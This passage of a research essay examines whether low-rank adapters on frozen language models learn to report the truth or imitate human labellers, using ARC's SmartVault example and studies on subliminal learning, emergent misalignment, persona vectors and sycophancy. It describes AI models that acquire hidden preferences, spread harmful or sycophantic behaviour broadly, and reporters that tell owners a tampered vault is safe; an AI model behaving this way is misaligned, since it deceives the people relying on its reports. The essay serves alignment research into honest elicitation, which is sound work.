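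Their explanation resembles the two-part code. A student that memorizes needs more information for every new list, but one that has learned what shaped the lists doesn't, so with enough lists the general solution is the simpler way to fit them. Repeating lists doesn't change which solution is simpler, because a memorized list needs no extra information the second time.

Feng and colleagues found similar effects with two other kinds of training data. One was a published dataset of answers to ordinary questions from a teacher with a preference for Catholicism. The dataset's creators had filtered out answers that referred to Catholicism. Students based on Gemma 3 4B named Catholicism in 53% of test answers at rank 2, 26% at rank 256 and 14% with full fine-tuning. An L2 penalty raised the rank-256 figure to 52%.

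The same kind of penalty raised full fine-tuning only from 14% to 21%, probably because the L2 penalty acts on a different quantity there. In full fine-tuning, it acts on the squared size of the update, which is the same whether the change is in one direction or spread over many, so it doesn't push toward low rank. In LoRA, it acts on A and B separately, which penalizes the sum of the strengths of the update's directions and so favors low rank. Developers who want a simplicity penalty may therefore get a stronger one from an adapter than from full fine-tuning, even with the same formula.

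In the other setting, the researchers selected pairs of existing answers that a model told to love owls would rank more strongly, and trained students to prefer the higher-ranked answer. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model made the students write about owls more often, but at the strongest penalty, some or all of this increase disappeared.

Feng and colleagues hypothesize that regularization favours simple solutions and that these preferences are simple changes to the student. They therefore expect the best rank for passing on a trait to depend on how complex the trait is.

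### Traits that need more than one direction

A few of Feng and colleagues' results fit this refinement. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Reproducing the full behaviour took about three directions of the teacher's update, and students learned the habit best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all with full fine-tuning. In a small image classifier, a student needed a rank of about 16 to learn to recognize ten digits. When they restricted the teacher's update to a lower rank, raising the student's rank stopped helping at about that lower rank.

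A rank-1 reporter could therefore be too small to implement a direct translator that needs several directions, and training would then produce a different solution that fits the labels.

Other results don't show the pattern. Students learned to count letters about equally well at ranks 1 to 128. The preference was also equally strong at all ranks when the researchers created it by altering the teacher's internal states instead of instructing it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) used 100,000 lists to train students that handle both images and text. The increase in the log-probability of the preferred answer fell only from 3.87 at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256. With that much data, Feng and colleagues' results would also predict only a small decline.

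*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an earlier post from the same project, reported the opposite trend for students trained on pairs of answers, with the preference growing stronger as rank increased. The later paper found a flat or falling trend across several datasets of this kind. Where the preference transferred at all, it transferred more strongly with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning.

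The choice of learning rate is a more serious limitation. For each rank, Feng and colleagues reported the rate that gave the strongest preference among students that still wrote coherently. A developer who doesn't know about the hidden preference would more likely choose the rate that best predicts new lists. With that rule, the preferences for cats and dolphins still weakened as rank increased, but those for owls and dogs were hardly passed on at any rank. The 87% therefore shows how strong the effect can be, but ordinary tuning would sometimes avoid it.

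### Staying close to the original model

Low rank also seems to keep a model's outputs close to what they were before training. Researchers measure the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible output the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. In reinforcement learning, they often penalize this divergence to stop the trained model from drifting too far from the original.

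In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained three models with one to three billion parameters on grade-school math problems, at ranks from 4 to 128. The divergence grew with rank in all three, and was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 or more as at ranks of 16 or less. Accuracy hardly changed with rank. Without a KL penalty, for example, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 76% of the test problems at rank 4 and 78% at rank 128.

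They compared a rank-16 LoRA adapter with full fine-tuning on the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B. The adapter's divergence was at least ten times smaller than the fully fine-tuned model's. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning mattered more than whether they added the KL penalty. Without that penalty, the fully fine-tuned model's reward collapsed to zero, while the adapter's stayed just below 4.

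Rottman and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the divergence for a network with a single layer. The rank enters it through the term

(2√r + √d + √k)²

where d and k are the matrix's output and input widths. If both widths are 4,096, going from rank 4 to rank 128 increases this term by only about 30%. The term also appears in an exponent, so the limit itself can grow faster, but it is too loose to predict the tenfold increase. The experiments are small as well, with 300 training steps, one random seed and one learning rate for all ranks. Some of the low-rank adapters may have stayed close to the original simply because that rate was too low for them.

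A model can also diverge little on the training task while changing a lot elsewhere. The cat-loving student still writes plausible lists of numbers, so a divergence measured on those lists would not reveal the large change in its favourite animal. Similarly, a reporter could change little on questions that people can label and a lot on questions they can't.

### Narrow training with broad effects

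Hidden preferences are mostly harmless, but researchers have seen something similar with harmful behaviour. When they fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, it often starts to behave badly on unrelated topics too, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, and in models as small as half a billion parameters.

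A model that behaves badly only in the narrow domain could also fit the training data, so this is again a case where training finds one of several possible solutions, here the broad one. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the broad and narrow solutions. According to Feng and colleagues, Soligo's team obtained the narrow solution by adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model.

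Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions without such a penalty. They varied the learning rate schedule, hoping that some runs would fit the narrow data equally well and behave better elsewhere, but found no strong examples. This supports the idea that the broad solution is easier to reach, although other training methods might find a narrow one.

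One explanation is that the broad solution is simpler to specify. Ordinary text includes a great deal by and about people who give harmful advice, so a model trained on it may well represent that kind of character as a single feature. Training can strengthen that feature everywhere without the extra condition needed to limit the change to computer code. A low-rank adapter, or a penalty on its weights, would then favour the broad solution.

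The evidence for this explanation is unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad effect as contested, and notes that measured misalignment can change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more brittle than earlier work had suggested. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, largely because their responses differed in length from the bad ones. After the researchers corrected for length, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

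A KL penalty narrows misalignment, yet a related penalty strengthened the students' interest in owls. The difference could come from where training measures the divergence. The owl students' training method compares the two models only on the pairs of answers in the training set, where an interest in owls hardly shows. To discourage a broad change, a penalty has to include prompts on which that change affects the output.

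For a reporter, this is easy to do with unrelated topics, because developers can require the adapter to leave the model's answers about cooking or geography unchanged. It is much harder with the vault, because the original model's answers about undetectable tampering may be wrong, so keeping the reporter close to them wouldn't make it honest.

### What "simple" means in these experiments

Most of what makes a student express a love of cats is already in the student before it trains on the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that the teacher's instruction has almost the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's internal states, and that the student learns a vector pointing in a similar direction. The adapter only has to shift the states in that direction. The frozen weights already contain the model's information about cats, and they turn the shift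 into changes in what the student says about animals, the stories it writes and its answers to everyday questions.

A solution is simple in this sense if the adapter can express it by adding little to the features the frozen model already has. This is close to having a short description length given the frozen model. It depends little on how complicated the resulting behaviour would look to a person.

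It also means that a solution can be simple for one model and not for another. Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same million lists, written by a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings, while a student based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named them in a few percent. The lists presumably reflect a link between cats and particular digits that is mostly specific to Qwen's weights, so Llama largely lacks this simple way to fit the lists. Zhang and colleagues found a related dependence for misalignment. They could use the internal states that a test question produced in a model before narrow training to predict how badly the model would respond to that question afterward.

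Most of these experiments used models that had already been through assistant training. A base model might have somewhat different features, but it would still have many that developers don't want a reporter to use. Low rank should help the direct translator if the easiest feature to read is the model's own estimate of what is true, and the human simulator if it is an estimate of what a person would say. More labels of the same kind wouldn't fix the second case, since they would mainly make memorizing less likely, and both general solutions would still fit them.

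## Why the simplest adapter may imitate people

A penalty on an adapter counts only what the adapter adds to the base model. ARC expected a complexity penalty to favour honesty because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. But a network trained on human writing already contains such a model, so the penalty doesn't count that model against an adapter that uses it. This is probably the strongest argument against the proposal, because the penalty could select the wrong reporter even if it measured simplicity perfectly.

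A reporter can imitate people with especially little added machinery when the predictor is a language model. The SmartVault's predictor outputs video, so a reporter would have to search its internal states for information about people. A base model's ordinary output is already a prediction of what a person would write. If developers give it a description of the footage followed by "The guard checked the screen and told the owner that the diamond was", it will continue with whatever a guard would probably say. Developers can create this human simulator by adding a sentence to the prompt, without training any adapter weights.

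### Two reporters measured from the base model

Given the frozen model, let D_T be the length in bits of the shortest direct translator and D_H that of the shortest human simulator. Both lengths depend on what the model already represents in an easily readable form. The numbers below are invented.

| What is easy to read in the frozen model | Direct translator (D_T) | Human simulator (D_H) | Shorter reporter |
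|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the facts nor people's answers | 6,000 | 9,000 | Translator, by 3,000 bits |
| Only people's answers | 6,000 | 500 | Simulator, by 5,500 bits |
| Only the facts | 400 | 9,000 | Translator, by 8,600 bits |
| Both | 400 | 500 | Translator, by 100 bits |

If neither a prediction of people's answers nor a signal for whether a statement is true is easy to read from the model, the translator has to encode how the model's variables correspond to human concepts, and the simulator has to include its own model of a person. ARC intended its penalty for this situation. The simulator becomes much simpler if the model already predicts people's answers, since it only has to read that prediction, and the translator becomes simpler in the same way if the model already has a signal for whether a statement is true.

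A language model almost certainly predicts people's answers, so which reporter is simplest depends on whether the facts are also easy to read from the model. If they aren't, the reporter that simulates people is much shorter. If they are, it is about the same length as the reporter that states the facts, and fairly minor things can decide between them.

Label errors are one example, because the simulator reproduces them and the translator doesn't. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the translator needs about 0.08 extra bits per label to account for the errors. This erases a 100-bit lead after about 1,240 labels and a 3,000-bit lead after about 37,000.

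This problem would exist without freezing. If developers trained the whole network under a single complexity penalty, both reporters would need the same knowledge of the world, including people. If that knowledge took a billion bits and only people's answers were easy to read from it, the translator would take 1,000,006,000 bits in total and the simulator 1,000,000,500. Freezing removes the billion bits from both totals, so the gap is 5,500 bits either way. The penalty would count a model of people if the reporter had to supply its own, but a small adapter can use the one already in the language model.

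### An attempt to make honest answering pay for itself

Christiano made this argument in several essays in 2021, before ARC's report. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a policy of giving whatever answer scores well, which includes more than imitating people. If developers changed the loss so that it no longer rewarded predicting human answers, a network could learn to predict whatever the new loss rewards.

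Hubinger (2021) worked through the problem with Christiano and stated it more precisely in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Both reporters share a world model and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, and differ only in the last step. The honest reporter translates the question into the model's internal language, finds the answer there and translates it back, so it needs a complete map between that language and English. The imitating reporter treats the question as a string of characters, which it doesn't have to understand. It looks for a conclusion of the form "a person asked this would answer that" and copies out the answer.

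Christiano's idea was to make the honest reporter's map save as much description elsewhere in the network as it adds. The network has two output heads, one honest and one imitating, and training specifies it in two stages. The first stage fixes both heads and all of the world model except the part that describes people. The second stage fills in that part, subject to the condition that the two heads agree on the training questions. Very few possible descriptions of people satisfy this condition, because the people described have to use language correctly. The honest head already specifies correct language use, so the description of people doesn't have to specify it again.

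With invented numbers, let the part about people take 1,000,000 bits, the honest head 6,000 and the imitating head 500. Imitation alone takes 1,000,500 bits. The two-headed network spends 6,500 bits on its heads, but if only one in 2^6,000 descriptions of people makes the heads agree, the condition saves 6,000 bits in the second stage. The total is

6,500 + (1,000,000 − 6,000) = 1,000,500

This is only a tie, and Christiano hoped to break it by adding examples where a more careful labelling process had caught the ordinary labellers' mistakes.

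Hubinger found several problems with the scheme. One is that it assumes the network can put its model of people in one group of weights and everything else in another without any extra penalty. A penalty on squared weights might instead favour spreading the computation evenly over both groups. Hubinger suggested avoiding this by letting the network grow, with a penalty proportional to its size.

A more serious problem is that a network can use the agreement condition for something other than comparing the two heads. The condition is in effect a check that the second stage has to pass and that takes no bits to specify. The network could use it to check that its world model is internally consistent, which might save far more bits than agreement about language. An honest network could run both checks, but their savings might overlap, and the honest head would then save fewer bits than it takes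 to specify. The network could also check that one part of each training input is predictable from the rest. Passing that check might require most of the world model, including natural language, and would leave the honest head almost nothing to save.

Hubinger tried to fix this by applying the condition to all possible inputs instead of just the training data. People can't answer every possible question, so the revised condition has to skip the questions that the modelled person wouldn't understand. The easiest way to satisfy it is then to model a person who understands nothing. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it basically fatal to the revised condition, unless developers could pick out a large set of basic questions without referring to the model of people.

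Even a repaired version wouldn't suit a frozen base model. The scheme saves bits by leaving the description of people blank until the honest head is in place. After text-prediction training, the base model's weights already contain that description, and an adapter can't save bits by constraining weights that no longer change. Developers would have to build the two stages into the base model's original training, which the proposal was supposed to leave alone.

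### Blocking access to the model of people

Another response is to stop the reporter from using what the predictor has learned about people. According to a summary posted under *A naive alignment strategy*, a later essay concluded that keeping information about people away from the model would help but would be hard in practice. It is even harder with a language model, because people wrote nearly all of its training text.

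Christiano and colleagues gave a different reason for not pursuing this, in an appendix on weight-sharing between the predictor and the human simulator. Even if developers blocked all reuse, the reporter could build its own model of people, and the resulting simulator could still be simpler than an honest translator if the predictor's concepts are remote enough from ours. In the invented example, blocking reuse raises the simulator from 500 bits to 9,000. The translator is then simpler if it takes 6,000 bits, but not if it takes 20,000.

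They therefore treated the self-contained simulator as the harder problem. Ruling it out would require something other than simplicity, and whatever worked would probably also rule out a simulator that reuses the predictor's knowledge. They also doubted that the translator could benefit from the predictor containing people. One of their other ideas was to favour reporters whose answers help to describe the predictor more briefly. But a human simulator describes the people in the predictor as well as a translator does, and may be shorter, so the translator would have to make up the difference by better describing everything else the predictor represents.

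This reasoning is about the worst case. Blocking reuse might help more with a small adapter, because the few million bits that a rank-1 adapter can hold don't seem like much room for a model of how a person interprets camera footage. But reuse is hard to block. Even if developers erased the internal directions that represent what people believe, the frozen model would keep its general ability to reason, and an adapter could probably use that to rebuild a rough simulator with little added complexity.

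### The truth may be just as easy to read

The best reply is that the base model may also hold the facts in a form that is easy to read. Hubinger thought it very plausible that this could erase honest answering's entire disadvantage. A world model that includes people must contain a lot about how they use language, and an honest reporter could reuse that information instead of storing its own map from facts to words.

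Measurements on language models give this some support. Translating English to French would require an enormous dictionary if someone had to write everything down. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a program of only 3,992 bits to raise the base model Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The program could be that short because the model had already learned French. An honest reporter might be short for the same reason if the model already links its internal states to the right words. Du and colleagues trained a truth probe on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and it also worked on the assistant version, which suggests that the model already has these links for simple facts.

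Hubinger also described two cases in which the reuse fails. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, it contains no convenient description of language to reuse. If it represents them at a higher level, including how they get from a question to an answer, it also represents their mistakes, and the simplest way to reuse the procedure copies the mistakes too. A language model seems closer to the second case, since it learned how people answer questions from their answers.

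The truth probes raise a similar doubt, because researchers test them on facts that people already know. For those facts, "true" and "what a well-informed writer would say" are the same, so a feature that represented only what such a writer would say would do well on every test. In the SmartVault, that feature would fail when the owner needs it, because no writer knows about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that models will become harder to understand as they reach and surpass human abilities. If so, it would be harder to tell whether a model is explaining what it has worked out or just predicting what a human would say.

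A reporter may also do something between translating everything the model knows and imitating people. The summary under *A naive alignment strategy* describes one that translates the model's concepts into human concepts or observations and then reasons from those. It would use some of what the model knows but ignore anything without a human counterpart. A language model can already do both steps, so the adapter for this reporter could be very short.

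If both reporters are only a few hundred bits long, description length may not settle which is simpler. The measured lengths are only upper bounds, and description length is defined only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used Python and didn't count the code in its libraries. The constant hardly matters when one program takes millions of bits and the other takes thousands, but it could easily exceed a difference of 100 bits. When the two reporters are this close, the practical question is which one training finds.

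### How readily fine-tuning selects a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a base model learns to write as a huge variety of characters, or personas, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that question, and they expect training to make the assistant more like that character in general. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains several odd results, including the broad misbehaviour that follows training on insecure code.

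One of their examples is close to what a human simulator does. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then said that the United States has 38 states. The model presumably still had the correct number in its weights, but it gave the number a nineteenth-century writer would have given. Training it to speak like a character had also led it to answer within the limits of that character's knowledge.

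A reporter's training labels come from careful people who watched the footage. Two kinds of character would give those labels, an honest observer who reports what the footage shows and an honest narrator who knows what happened. Outside fiction, human writing contains far more observers than all-knowing narrators. If training selects the observer, the reporter will be honest in the ordinary sense, but it will still say that the diamond is safe when the camera is showing a photograph of it.

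The vault's labels fit both characters equally well, whereas archaic names fit a nineteenth-century writer much better than a modern one, so the bird example is an imperfect match. Developers might be able to use the prompt to favour the character who answers correctly. Marks and colleagues describe inoculation prompting, in which researchers train on the same insecure code but change the prompts so that the user asks for it. The broad misbehaviour then disappears, since writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest a malicious character. Similarly, developers could tell the reporter during training that it has access to everything in the vault and should answer correctly even if the camera is misleading. This would be easy and wouldn't change any labels, but a model could still treat the instruction as part of a story about an observer.

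Choosing a base model over a finished assistant wouldn't avoid such characters. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four traits in checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. One was sycophancy, or agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. At each checkpoint, they prompted the model to write as a character with the trait and as one without it, and computed a vector from the difference between the average internal states. They then added this vector to the model's internal states during ordinary text generation to see whether the trait became stronger.

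Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of text-prediction training. Vectors from early checkpoints still worked on the finished assistant, although their direction differed noticeably from that of vectors taken at the end of text-prediction training. The traits developed at different speeds, and humour had barely emerged by the end. Results were qualitatively similar for a second model, Apertus-8B. Freezing an earlier checkpoint therefore probably wouldn't produce a capable predictor that lacks a tendency to agree with people. However, agreeing with a stated opinion is easier than working out what an observer would believe, so these results don't show that the base model already contains a complete human simulator.

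### Whether a lower rank changes the choice

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far a character trait spreads when training covers only one subject. They trained five assistant models to give unsafe medical or extreme-sports advice, or to agree with users' false beliefs about law or medicine, then tested them on other subjects. They used full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters with ranks from 1 to 256.

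The researchers put the rates of bad answers in the training subject and the new subject on a suitable scale. For each pair of subjects, the rate in the new subject then rose with the rate in the training subject along nearly the same line for most models and settings. A steeper line means the trait spreads more. Changing the rank hardly affected the slope. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slopes for unsafe advice with LoRA and with full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13, and changing the weight decay made no more difference than that. Settings that reduced the spread did so mostly by making the model learn less of the trait.

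This result need not conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that low rank strengthens hidden preferences, because the two experiments tested different things. A student trained on lists of numbers can fit them with or without acquiring a love of cats, and rank affects which solution it finds. Mukherjee and colleagues used training answers that display the trait openly, and compared models that had learned it equally well. Together the results suggest that rank can influence whether a model picks up a trait, but has little effect on how far the trait spreads afterwards.

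The location of the trained weights made more difference. When the researchers trained only the last three layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slopes for unsafe advice fell by a median of 0.28. This would be another reason to put a reporter in the late layers, which also leaves most of the predictor's states unchanged. But sycophancy spread almost completely wherever the trained layers were. A model that had learned to agree with users about law agreed with them about finance, security and sports at about the same rate. Sycophancy is the trait that most resembles a human simulator, so this result makes it less likely that late layers or a low rank would contain one.

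Truthfulness may spread in the same way. Mukherjee and colleagues cite Joshi and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning a model on true answers made it more accurate on questions about subjects not covered in the fine-tuning. This is encouraging for a reporter, but it doesn't show whether the model has become a direct translator or is imitating a truthful person, who can still be fooled by a photograph.

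No published experiment seems to have varied an adapter's rank while measuring whether it learned the truth or its labellers' systematic mistakes. The closest work is probably *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026), which found in theory and in experiments that low-rank adapters resist wrong labels, and that comparing adapters of different ranks helps detect them. But its theory considers only the fraction of labels that are wrong, not whether the errors follow a pattern. An adapter has to memorize patternless errors one by one, which is hard at a low rank. But if the errors all come from people trusting a camera they shouldn't have trusted, one short rule covers them, and a model of people already contains that rule. Low rank could then make the adapter more likely to learn the mistakes, and adapters of every rank might agree on them.

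A direct test wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could write scenarios in which they know both the truth and what a misled observer would say, and train adapters on a base model using only the scenarios where the two agree. They would do this at several ranks, tuning the learning rate for each, and then test each adapter on scenarios where the observer is wrong. Adding small shares of systematic labelling mistakes to the training data would show how many it takes to turn a truthful adapter into an imitator.

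## Whether an adapter can answer without using the base model's knowledge

A direct translator and a human simulator both take something from the base model, either its representation of the facts or its picture of what people believe. An adapter could also do well on the training questions while taking neither. Its answers would then reveal nothing about what the base model knows, even when they were correct. In the SmartVault, this could happen in three ways:

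- The adapter stores answers from its training data, such as "yes" for one particular scenario.
- The adapter works the answer out afresh from the text of the scenario. It might learn that a mention of a ladder usually means the diamond is gone, and ignore whatever the base model has computed about the diamond.
- The adapter overwrites the base model's early states. Weights in the first few layers write "the diamond is safe" into those states, and the frozen later layers turn that into a fluent answer.

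An adapter always needs the frozen base model to read the question and produce the words of the answer, so this dependence doesn't show that it uses the base model's knowledge. A better test is whether the answer would change if only the base model's representation of the fact changed.

### Stored answers

Developers can test whether an adapter has only memorized answers by holding back some of the labelled scenarios from training. If it has, it will do no better than guessing on them. But the test won't detect an adapter that has stored a fact that applies to many scenarios. If three hundred training scenarios involve the same faulty lock, the adapter can store the fact that the lock fails and apply it correctly to new scenarios, whether or not the base model contained that fact.

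Planting made-up facts in the training data helps measure whether an adapter can answer without the base model's knowledge. Tan and colleagues mixed questions about their secret codes into a larger set of questions. Most of the questions came with an invented personnel record and asked for one field of it, so the model could read the answer from the prompt. The secret codes appeared in no prompt, so the adapter could answer those questions only from its own weights. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered every new record question correctly and had also stored most of the secret codes. A perfect score on questions whose answers are in the prompt therefore doesn't rule out that the adapter has stored answers to other questions in its weights.

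The adapter stored much more of a secret when the training data repeated it. An eight-digit secret contains 26.4 bits, and the adapter stored 4.5 of them when the secret appeared once, 18.9 when it appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared sixteen times. Developers could plant a few such facts in a reporter's training data to see how much repetition their own method needs before it starts storing them.

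In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to address a similar problem with probes. A control task gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A language model's internal states can't contain these labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have learned them word by word. If a probe does well on both the real task and the control, it may have learned the real task by itself too. For the vault, developers could give each tool a random label and train the same adapter design to predict it.

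In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring the description length of the labels given the internal states, instead of the probe's accuracy. Two probes can be equally accurate even though one needs far more weights or training examples, and description length reflects that difference. If developers replace 10,000 yes-or-no labels with coin flips, no reporter can bring the combined length of the adapter and the labels much below 10,000 bits. If the real labels give a total of 1,500 bits, something in the scenarios or the base model accounts for the difference. But the total doesn't reveal which, because a rule about ladders is also short and also works on new scenarios.

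### The same adapter on a random network

A more direct control is to replace the base model's pretrained weights with random numbers, freeze them, and train the same adapter design on the same labels. This keeps the architecture but removes what the model learned in pretraining. If the adapter does just as well as it did on the pretrained model, it doesn't need the base model's knowledge to fit those labels.

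Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, tried this on a wide range of tasks. Each layer of their networks computes

βWh + (α/r)BAh

where h is the layer's input, W is random and frozen, and β is a single trained number that sets how much the random matrix counts. They also trained the output layer and, in language models, the vectors that represent the input tokens.

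| Task | Adapter on a random network | Fully trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits (rank 8) | 96.8% | about 98% |
| Recognizing objects in small photographs (rank 16) | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Predicting deaths in intensive care (rank 1; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.832 | 0.836 |
| Predicting the next token, 900 million parameters (rank 8; loss, lower is better) | 3.95 | 3.16 |

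Hazan and colleagues report recovering 96% to 100% of full performance across nine benchmarks, which makes random networks sound better than they are. Two of the nine results, on film reviews and photographs of flowers, used pretrained networks, and performance on the flowers fell by about 40 percentage points with random weights. Random networks also fall well short of full performance on language. The losses in the table mean that the fully trained network was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely tokens, and the random network with an adapter as if it were choosing among 52. The gap narrowed somewhat between 300 million and 900 million parameters.

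On the digits, accuracy at rank 8 was still 96% when the researchers set W to zero, so the adapter didn't need the network. This is a concern for a reporter because the vault's owners deliberately train it on easy scenarios. If an adapter can label those scenarios without any knowledge of vaults, a high score on them is weak evidence that it uses the base model's knowledge.

If an adapter fails when a different base model is swapped in, that doesn't prove it was using the original model's knowledge. In another experiment with the digits, the researchers trained a single adapter on three random networks at once, with the digits 1 to 3 on one network, 4 to 6 on another and 7 to 9 on the third. On each network, the adapter recognized that network's own digits 97% to 99% of the time and misclassified the others. Its behavior depended completely on the frozen weights, even though they held no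 knowledge of digits.

It's less clear whether a smaller adapter relies more on the frozen network. When the researchers replaced the network's random weights with new ones after every pass through the data, accuracy fell from 93% to 68% at rank 2 but only from 97% to 96% at rank 8. They suggest that a low-rank adapter depends on a stable network because it has too little capacity to learn the task alone, which would favor small reporters. But when they trained adapters on a fixed random network and then removed the network, accuracy at rank 2 was still about 91%. So the drop at rank 2 may be mostly because a small adapter is harder to train when the network's weights keep changing.

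For questions in English, the random-network control is informative mainly when the adapter does well, which shows that it doesn't need the base model's knowledge. If it does badly, the reason may only be that a random network can't process English. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) found that a pretrained RoBERTa-base did much better than a randomly initialized one at the same LoRA rank, but the pretrained version had learned both English and facts, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Developers should also let training rescale the random network's output scores, since a poor scale alone can make an adapter store far less. A more useful control would be a network that processes English well and lacks only the fact in question.

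### Answers worked out from the text

A simple check is to give the same text and question to a model without access to the internal states. If that model does as well as the reporter, the reporter's accuracy is not evidence that it reads those states.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to methods that put a model's internal states into words. A second model, which can be a copy of the first, receives the states and answers questions about them. The paper tests one method that fine-tunes the second model for this task and one that uses it unchanged. The questions are about simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text.

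| Model | Fine-tuned reader of states | Untrained reader of states | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The text-only model did at least as well in both cases, so good scores on these questions can't show that a reader uses anything beyond the text.

Withholding the text from the reporter doesn't ensure that it uses the base model's knowledge. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the internal states at one layer, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. The copy answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, against 79% for the fine-tuned reader, and 76% of the questions about athletes' sports, against 84%. The states evidently contain enough of the text for a reader to recover it and answer from it. A head on a frozen model could do the same, even though it can't alter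 the states it reads.

Their better test used facts that the target model had learned and the reader hadn't. They trained the target on biographies and interviews of invented people, each with attributes such as a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. In one version, the names fitted the attributes. The fine-tuned reader got 72% of the countries right, and a model given only the text got 36%, presumably by guessing from the names. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, the reader's score fell to 3%. Its answers also matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned. With invented names and invented attributes, every method scored zero on every question, although the researchers had confirmed that the target had learned the answers.

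They then did the reverse, giving the reader knowledge of the invented world that the target lacked. A faithful reader should have got nothing right, but the fine-tuned one answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses could account for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. The result with shuffled attributes is stronger evidence that the reader used its own knowledge.

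A reporter adapter differs from these readers because it shares its frozen weights with the predictor. If the owner asks whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck, an answer from those weights is what the owner wants. But if the question is about one particular night in the vault, the owner wants to know what the predictor worked out when it predicted the footage. The frozen network can instead reread the description and draw a sensible conclusion that a careful human reader could also draw.

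Developers could adapt the test with invented people to a frozen base model. They would make two copies of the model and continue training each on text prediction, using two sets of documents that differ in a single fact, such as whether a certain kind of lock opens when it gets cold. They would freeze both copies, attach the same trained adapter to each, and ask a question that doesn't mention the fact. If each answer fits the version of the fact in that copy's documents, the adapter must be using something the copies learned. The adapter's training should not involve the fact, because the adapter might then store one of the two answers.

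### Identical text with different internal states

Changing the internal states directly gives even more control, because researchers can keep the text identical. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a fixed vector to a model's internal states while the model processed a neutral task and its own answer. The vector was a direction that earlier work had linked to pain, a direction for sadness or fear, or a random direction. Some runs had no added vector. Ferrara then asked whether anything had changed and, if so, what.

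Untrained models from the Llama and Qwen families almost never reported the pain direction, but their state just before the report still contained the information. A linear probe on that state distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy.

Ferrara then trained a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices to name the added direction, using 80 tasks. The transcript always contained the answer the model had written without any added vector, so the text was identical across conditions. The adapter named the condition correctly on all 40 held-out tasks at each of the three strengths tested, in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It also did so when Ferrara asked the question with wording absent from its training.

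Keeping the text fixed was necessary because an added vector usually changes what a model writes. Ferrara took answers written under the pain direction at its highest strength and showed them to an unmodified model as if someone else had written them. The unmodified model identified pain in 15% to 79% of cases, depending on which model had written the answers. An adapter trained on those answers could have done fairly well from the words alone.

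This is good evidence that a small adapter can read an internal state. The text can't explain the result, and neither can memorized answers, since the tasks were new and the same task appeared with different correct answers. But the adapter learned something quite narrow. In a further test, Ferrara trained an adapter on six directions (pain, fear, joy, the ocean, bread and a random one) and tested it on five others.

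| Model | Trained directions named correctly | New directions named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% to 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |

The adapter on Qwen reported sadness as pain every time, anger as fear 70% of the time, and calm as no change. When Ferrara asked how the model felt, without mentioning any intervention, the same adapter named anger correctly in 51% of trials, so the failure partly depends on the wording. Training had never rewarded the names of the new states, so the adapter may have learned to avoid them.

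Ferrara cautions that such an adapter may create a way of reporting the state rather than reveal one the model already had. For the vault, the narrowness is the bigger problem. A direct translator should report that the camera is showing a photograph even if no training scenario included one. An adapter that has learned to recognize a few states from training might label this new state as the most similar of those, which could well be "the diamond is safe".

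### Content that the adapter writes itself

An adapter with weights in the early layers can pass a test for reading internal states and still mislead, because it may have produced those states itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) studies adapters that produce such states by design. The adapters learn new preferences, and the paper examines whether the model can then report them.

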